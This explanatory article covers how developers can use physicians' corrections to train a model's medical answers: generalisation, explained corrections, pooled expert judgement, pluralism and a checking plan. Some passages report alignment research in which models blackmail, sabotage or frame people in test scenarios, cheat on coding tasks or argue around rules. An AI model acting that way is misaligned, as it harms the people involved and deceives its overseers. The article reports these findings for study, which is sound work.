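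Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that broad misalignment usually increased as a model learned the narrow data better. They tried several training schedules, but none taught the narrow lesson alone. Earlier work they cite found that training reaches the general lesson more easily than the narrow one. A developer therefore cannot assume that the kidney correction will teach the model only the cautious reading, "ask about the kidneys for gabapentin".

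### Good behaviour learned in one field

Sometimes the developer wants the model to learn a broad lesson. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour learned in health would carry over to other areas. They trained two models at OpenAI with the same amount of computing. One received only the standard training data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as honesty, openness about uncertainty and avoiding unnecessary risks.

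The health-trained model scored higher on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average gain across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and the score on one test fell significantly. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. In a separate experiment, the researchers left health and science out of the special data, and the model still improved on tests of health advice.

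This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because it shows that training in one field can improve behaviour in very different ones. But a language model generated the health conversations from descriptions of 15 general traits and of the field, along with criteria for judging each answer. The designers deliberately built the general traits into the conversations, while one physician who corrects whatever is wrong with each answer may never make such traits clear.

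Skills can carry over too. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans, using marking criteria that another model had extracted from published papers. Training on papers from one field also improved plans in others, according to a panel of AI judges. Human experts checked only the machine learning plans, and preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. Many requirements of a good plan, such as a fair comparison, are the same in every field. Asking for missing facts is also useful in every field, but knowing which facts matter for a particular drug is specific to that drug.

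### Teaching with reasons

Explaining a correction is another way to show a model which lesson to draw from it. Anthropic took this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. An earlier version listed standalone principles. The new one mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

The main evidence that explanations help comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which used fictional scenarios where a model could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

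The researchers then tried conversations that were much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution was especially important, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

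These differences are large, but they don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The researchers got examples with more ethical reasoning by adding instructions about values when they generated the answers. Those instructions, and the rewriting step, could have improved the answers in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they compared this with using no such documents, so the result doesn't show that the new constitution works better than the old list of principles.

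A more direct comparison found little benefit from explaining rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained three versions of a model, each on a different constitution with the same rules. One constitution justified the rules by appealing to a value, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third gave no justification. The three versions behaved much alike before and after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. The explanations did not make the model noticeably more honest or less likely to argue its way around a rule.

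The two results may be compatible. The value in the second study was loyalty to one country, which is a strained reason for being honest or avoiding harm. Kutasov's examples applied reasons to the details of each situation, showing how a reason leads to a decision. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one fairly small model and trained it once on each constitution, and they warn that their finding may depend on the constitutions they chose. On balance, the evidence favours explaining corrections, but it doesn't show that every explanation works.

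In the kidney example, the physician could add one sentence: "The kidneys remove gabapentin, so it can build up if they work poorly." This gives the model a reason to ask the same question about other drugs that the kidneys remove, but not to add warnings to a recipe. To get the model to ask for a child's weight before suggesting paracetamol, the physician would need a more general reason, such as "A safe dose depends on facts about the patient that the user hasn't given." Both sentences refer to a fault in a particular answer, unlike the general criteria that failed to help a small model predict experts' scores.

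A reason that is too broad can also spread a mistake. If the physician writes "The kidneys remove most painkillers", the model may start asking about kidney function whenever someone asks about paracetamol, even though the liver breaks down most of that drug. But a pharmacologist can easily check a written reason.

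## When to add more experts, and how

A pharmacologist checks a physician's reason for a correction in order to catch mistakes. A developer might also ask people who take blood thinners how much pain they would put up with to avoid a bleed, so that those who live with the consequences have a say.

To reduce error, the developer needs accurate judges who make different mistakes, and can stop adding them once the verdicts stop improving. If the goal is to represent the people affected, the developer needs a fair sample of them, whether or not they know any pharmacology. For example, 20 cardiologists can quickly settle whether methotrexate is taken weekly, a question 20 patients couldn't help with. But if the cardiologists also decide how much pain a patient should accept, their answers don't tell the developer what patients think.

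### Which mistakes averaging removes

Suppose *M* experts estimate the same quantity. If each expert's errors have variance *σ*² and the errors of any two experts correlate at *ρ*, the variance of the error in their average is

*σ*² [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M*]

Adding experts shrinks (1 − *ρ*)/*M*, because one expert's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. It doesn't change *ρ*, which measures the extent to which the experts err on the same cases. The table gives the typical error of the average as a percentage of one expert's error.

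| Experts | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% | 82% |
| 9 | 33% | 61% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 55% | 77% |

Two experts whose errors correlate at 0.3 do about as well as seven whose errors correlate at 0.6. A developer who starts with one physician may therefore gain more by adding another who trained elsewhere than by adding several of the first physician's colleagues.

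Voting can make shared mistakes worse. If nine physicians are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. But if they all learned a subject from the same outdated textbook, and each is right only 30% of the time on it, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

Experts who discuss a case before judging it can copy one another's mistakes, so they should judge separately first. Discussion is still useful afterwards. It helped the retina specialists find cases that their majority vote had missed.

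### Pooled diagnoses

Medicine has the best evidence on how much pooling helps. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise. Each user listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. The researchers gave a user's top diagnosis a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's weights across a group. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included one the case's author intended.

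Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, groups of two 75.0%, groups of five 80.3% and groups of nine 85.6%. Some of that gain could come from groups having three chances to be right, while a user who named only one diagnosis had one. But when the researchers allowed each user and each group only one diagnosis, groups of nine still led individuals by about 20 percentage points.

Groups of non-specialists also beat single specialists in the specialists' own fields. On 166 such cases, single specialists were right 66.3% of the time, and pairs of doctors or students from other fields were right 77.7% of the time. But the specialists did barely better than individual non-specialists (63.9%), so these written cases may not have required much specialist knowledge. Experts had a clearer advantage in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, where it took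 eight pooled non-experts (68.5%) to match one expert (68.4%).

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, tested whether groups could beat their best member, which is harder than beating the average one. They had 101 radiologists' readings of 182 mammograms and knew which women had cancer. On average, a radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer for more tests and 33.6% of those without it. Wolf and colleagues then formed random groups and counted a woman as recalled if the share of the group in favour reached a set quorum.

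With a lower quorum, a group of five radiologists caught 86.1% of cancers at about the same false alarm rate as a single radiologist. With a higher quorum, the group caught about as many cancers as a single radiologist, but its false alarm rate fell to 22.6%. Groups outperformed their best member, and the gains levelled off at around nine radiologists. A panel can therefore rank cases better than its members do, but whoever sets the quorum still has to decide how to trade misses against false alarms.

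### When one good expert beats the group

Pooling helped the radiologists because most were of roughly similar ability. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues examined the role of similar ability in 2016, using more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. Groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate, and when accuracy varied too much, following the best doctor worked better regardless of group size.

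A three-person vote shows why. Suppose one physician is right 90% of the time, two colleagues are each right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability

0.9 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + 0.1 × *q*²

When *q* is 80%, the majority is right 92.8% of the time, which is more often than the best physician. When *q* is 70%, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker physicians outvote the best one too often. The majority and the best physician are equally accurate when *q* is exactly 75%.

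The weighting formula that Wolf and colleagues used gives the same answer. It weights each vote by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the person's accuracy. A physician who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 75% of the time gets 1.10, so the best physician's vote counts as much as two of the others'. The best physician's vote would also narrowly outweigh the combined votes of five people who are each right 60% of the time.

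To use this, a developer has to know who the best expert is. In *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs and magnetic resonance imaging*, Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018) made their test realistic by including this step. For every possible trio of raters, they used 70% of the spine images to identify the best member, then compared that person with the trio's majority on the other 30%. The majority did better than the average rater, but worse than the best rater when the three differed widely in skill.

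Doctors' confidence is a poor substitute for known diagnoses. *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard, 2024) simulated groups of family doctors. Giving every diagnosis an equal vote clearly beat the average doctor, while choosing diagnoses by confidence made only a marginal difference.

### Choosing and weighting experts by test

In the 1980s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for testing experts before combining their judgements. Analysts ask each expert to estimate quantities in the expert's field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside the expert's ranges. If five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated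 expert would miss five or more only about 0.2% of the time.

The method multiplies a score for this statistical accuracy by a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts with a higher combined score get more weight, and some get none.

In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) analysed 49 panels that had used the method on subjects such as volcanoes, air safety and infectious disease. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed the usual 5% test of statistical accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did.

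They also tested the hypothesis that some experts do better than others only by luck. For each panel, they created 1,000 scrambled versions by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If differences between experts were random, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average accuracy above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, but 20 did. Using data extended to 530 experts and 580 questions, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) rejected the hypothesis in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, even at very strict levels of significance.

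The practical benefit of performance weighting is smaller than the headline figures suggest, because most of the improvement came from asking experts how uncertain they were. In the 2020 paper, the baseline prediction was a plain average of the experts' medians. Combining their full probability distributions improved on it by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights. The 2019 version calculated such percentages by dividing the baseline's error by the new method's error. If the 2020 paper did the same, equal weighting cut the error by about 32% and performance weighting by about 39%.

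This may matter most for quantities with no natural upper limit. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), experts' single-number forecasts contained such extreme errors that averaging more forecasts could make the result worse. Errors this extreme are possible in an estimate of how many people a drug harms, but not in a physician's mark out of ten.

Critics doubt that the tests measure the right thing. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that substantive expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to help much. A physician might give excellent ranges for how often drugs cause bleeding and still be poor at spotting what is missing from an answer.

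Even a valid test can give unstable weights if it is short. For two unbiased experts with typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, give the ideal weight on the first as

*w*₁ = (1 − *ρs*) / (1 + *s*² − 2*ρs*), where *s* = *σ*₁/*σ*₂

If two experts' errors correlate at 0.8 and are equally large, each expert should get half the weight. If the second expert's errors are 25% larger and the correlation is the same, the first should get all of it. A small sample can't reliably distinguish these situations, so Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether there are enough past judgements to trust a weighted average over a simple one.

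Cooke's data show this instability. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers recalculated the weights using 13 questions at a time. Eight experts received some weight on at least one set of questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels on questions not used to set the weights, so the method works better on average than its individual weights might suggest. A developer with a few dozen test cases can reasonably use them to reject an expert who does badly, but shouldn't rely on small differences between those who pass.

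### Agreement as a clue to accuracy

If no answers are known, agreement with other people gives some indication of accuracy. Suppose an expert is right with probability *pᵢ* on yes-or-no questions and a colleague is right with probability *p*. If their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*pᵢp* + (1 − *pᵢ*)(1 − *p*)

Better experts agree with their colleagues more often, as long as those colleagues are right more than half the time. If a colleague is right 80% of the time, an expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with that colleague on 74% of cases, and an expert who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%.

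Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, used cases with known outcomes to compare people's accuracy with their average agreement with others. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 for radiologists reading mammograms, 0.83 for dermatologists, and 0.84 for both political forecasters and people guessing which of two cities was larger. Good judges agreed with one another more than bad judges did, since bad judges made different mistakes.

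When most people were wrong about a case, agreement no longer indicated accuracy. The method would therefore have given Barry Marshall and Robin Warren low scores for their correct but unpopular view of stomach ulcers. It also needs at least three experts, because with only two, each agrees with the other equally often.

### How many raters for each answer

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between having more answers rated and having more people rate each one. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*, using datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They simulated a model A that gives verdicts with the same probabilities as people do, and a model B that is the same but with some random noise added. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably show A to be better.

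The table gives their results with 30% noise. Matching the majority means predicting the most common verdict, while matching the spread means predicting what share of people give each verdict.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Ratings needed to test matching the majority | Ratings needed to test matching the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (120 per item) |
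| Safety of chatbot conversations | 3 | 1,000 (1 per item) | 500 (80 per item) |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2 | 2,500 (2 per item) | 1,000 (140 per item) |
| Tweets about work: point of view | 5 | 250 (1 per item) | 250 (40 per item) |
| Tweets about work: job changes | 12 | 500 (100 per item) | 250 (240 per item) |

Spending the budget on more items was usually the best way to test whether a model matches the majority, except when there were 12 possible verdicts. Testing whether it captures the range of opinion took many raters per item. Google Research concludes in its 2026 summary of this work that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if a team divides them well.

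That total is encouraging, but it is not a guide to testing a general model. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because model B is noisy on all of them. A real model might handle those eight comments well and fail on a subject none of them mentions. Pandita and colleagues also had no budget to test their advice on newly collected data.

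The simulation treated every rating as if it came from a different person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the same people rating whole batches of 20 toxic comments. This raised the number of ratings needed to test agreement with the majority from 500 to 2,500, because an unusually strict rater affects a whole batch.

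To find factual errors, a developer can spend its budget on having one expert judge many answers and a second expert judge a sample of them. To learn how people differ over the right amount of warning, it makes more sense to show a few carefully chosen answers to many people.

### Who has authority over values?

A physician may know better than anyone how often ibuprofen causes bleeding in people on warfarin, but that doesn't mean the physician knows how much pain is worth bearing to avoid that risk. The medical ethicist Robert Veatch called this mistaken inference the "generalization of expertise" in a 1973 article of that name. The argument is that facts about bleeding can't determine how bad a bleed is compared with a year of knee pain, and the physician's training covers only the facts.

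Some philosophers reply that people can be experts on moral questions too. In *Moral Experts* (1972), Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to collect the facts and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than other people. Ethicists can point out that a rule contradicts itself or treats similar patients differently for no reason. A physician who has watched many patients live with the results of such choices may also notice harms that others overlook.

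This reply is plausible, but it is hard to tell who the moral experts are. Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, and there are none about how to weigh pain against risk. Training doesn't even guarantee consistent judgements. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected those of other academics. Inconsistency may not rule out skill, since radiologists are inconsistent too, but researchers can check radiologists' skill against what happens to patients.

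David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others doesn't by itself give someone authority over them. A patient can accept that a physician has thought harder about risk and still object to the physician choosing for them. So moral expertise, if it exists, is a good reason for developers to consult ethicists and experienced clinicians, but a weak reason to let one of them set the standard for everyone.

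### Keeping disagreement visible

Adding affected people does not help much if the developer then combines their answers into one. Suppose 60% of people on blood thinners want a one-line warning and 40% want a full list of danger signs. A majority vote leaves the 40% without the list, and an average produces a medium-length warning that neither group asked for.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three alternatives. An "Overton pluralistic" model presents the range of reasonable answers together. A "steerably pluralistic" model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population does. The paper also reports evidence that standard alignment training can make a model's spread of answers less like that of real people.

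For the ibuprofen question, steering seems the most useful. The model could state the danger in one line and offer the full list to anyone who wants it. Matching the population's distribution would work poorly here because each patient would get a short or long warning by chance. It suits tasks such as predicting how a group of patients would answer a survey.

All of these methods still need experts. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" should not be among them, no matter how many people believe it. Experts can rule out answers on factual grounds and let others choose among the rest.

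Researchers have since tried to build and measure such models. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) connects a main model to several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. The main model can summarise the smaller models' comments, follow one of them or combine their probabilities. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2025) asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' answers represented their views. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 means that an answer covers every distinct viewpoint.

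Another approach makes the choice of people explicit. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each annotator would judge a comment. A developer then chooses the make-up of a "jury", and the model predicts its verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The developer still decides who sits on the jury, but other people can see and challenge that decision.

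All these methods need a record of who gave each verdict. A developer who stores only the majority's answer can't recover the minority's view later, so it is worth keeping each person's verdict even before deciding how to use it.

### A checking plan for a team with one main expert

Suppose a team has one physician, who will correct 2,000 of a general model's answers about medicines. At five minutes each, that takes about 167 hours. The team has roughly a fifth of that time to check the physician's work. The sample sizes and thresholds below are reasonable starting points, but no study has established them.

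1. **State the scope.** Before starting, the physician lists the subjects and users that the corrections should cover, such as common medicines for adults, and those they should not, such as pregnancy. The physician then labels each correction as a matter of fact, a matter of standard, or both, and skips questions outside the scope.

2. **Hide some repeats.** The team shows the physician 100 of the answers again, mixed in with new ones. The spine raters in the 2018 study read their images twice, three months apart, and a similar gap would make it hard to remember individual answers. If 92 of the 100 verdicts stay the same, the physician's rate of self-disagreement is about 8%.

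3. **Add known-answer cases.** The team mixes in 50 dangerous answers and 50 safe ones whose status doesn't depend on the physician's opinion. A pharmacologist can help to choose them, using evidence from patients where possible, because another physician might share the first one's mistakes. Including safe answers reveals a physician who catches every danger by failing nearly everything. Ten cases would be too few, since someone who gets nine right out of ten could have a true accuracy as low as 56%. Even a physician who catches all 50 dangerous answers could still be missing about 6% of such answers.

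4. **Bring in a second expert on a sample.** A physician who trained elsewhere judges 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the first physician's verdicts. If the two disagree on 40 of them, the rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Since the first physician's self-disagreement is 8%, much of the remainder probably reflects stable differences between the two. The team can also calculate kappa. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) suggests using agreement between raters as a rough sign of how misleading it would be to treat one rater as the truth, and reports kappas from 0.09 to 0.94 in public datasets.

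5. **Add a third expert only where the two disagree.** Wolf and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for mammograms, in which two radiologists read each one and a larger group decides the disputed cases. Here the third expert would see 40 answers.

These checks add 440 judgements, or about 37 hours. What the team does next depends on what they find.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The physician changes more than 10% of verdicts on repeats | Clarify the criteria, then have the physician regrade the affected answers |
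| The physician passes a dangerous known-answer case | Hold back all corrections on that subject until a specialist has reviewed them |
| The experts disagree about a fact | Check the evidence, and ask a specialist if it is unclear |
| Disagreements cluster in one subject, such as kidney disease | Recruit an expert in that subject to take over its corrections |
| The experts agree on the facts but not on how much to warn | Show a few versions to a broad sample of affected users, and record the range of their answers |
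| Training changes the model's answers outside the stated scope | Have someone qualified in those subjects judge the changes before release |

Good results apply only to the subjects and users the team sampled. If the team extends the model to children's medicines, it needs new known-answer cases and a second expert who treats children, even if the first physician passed every check on adult medicines.
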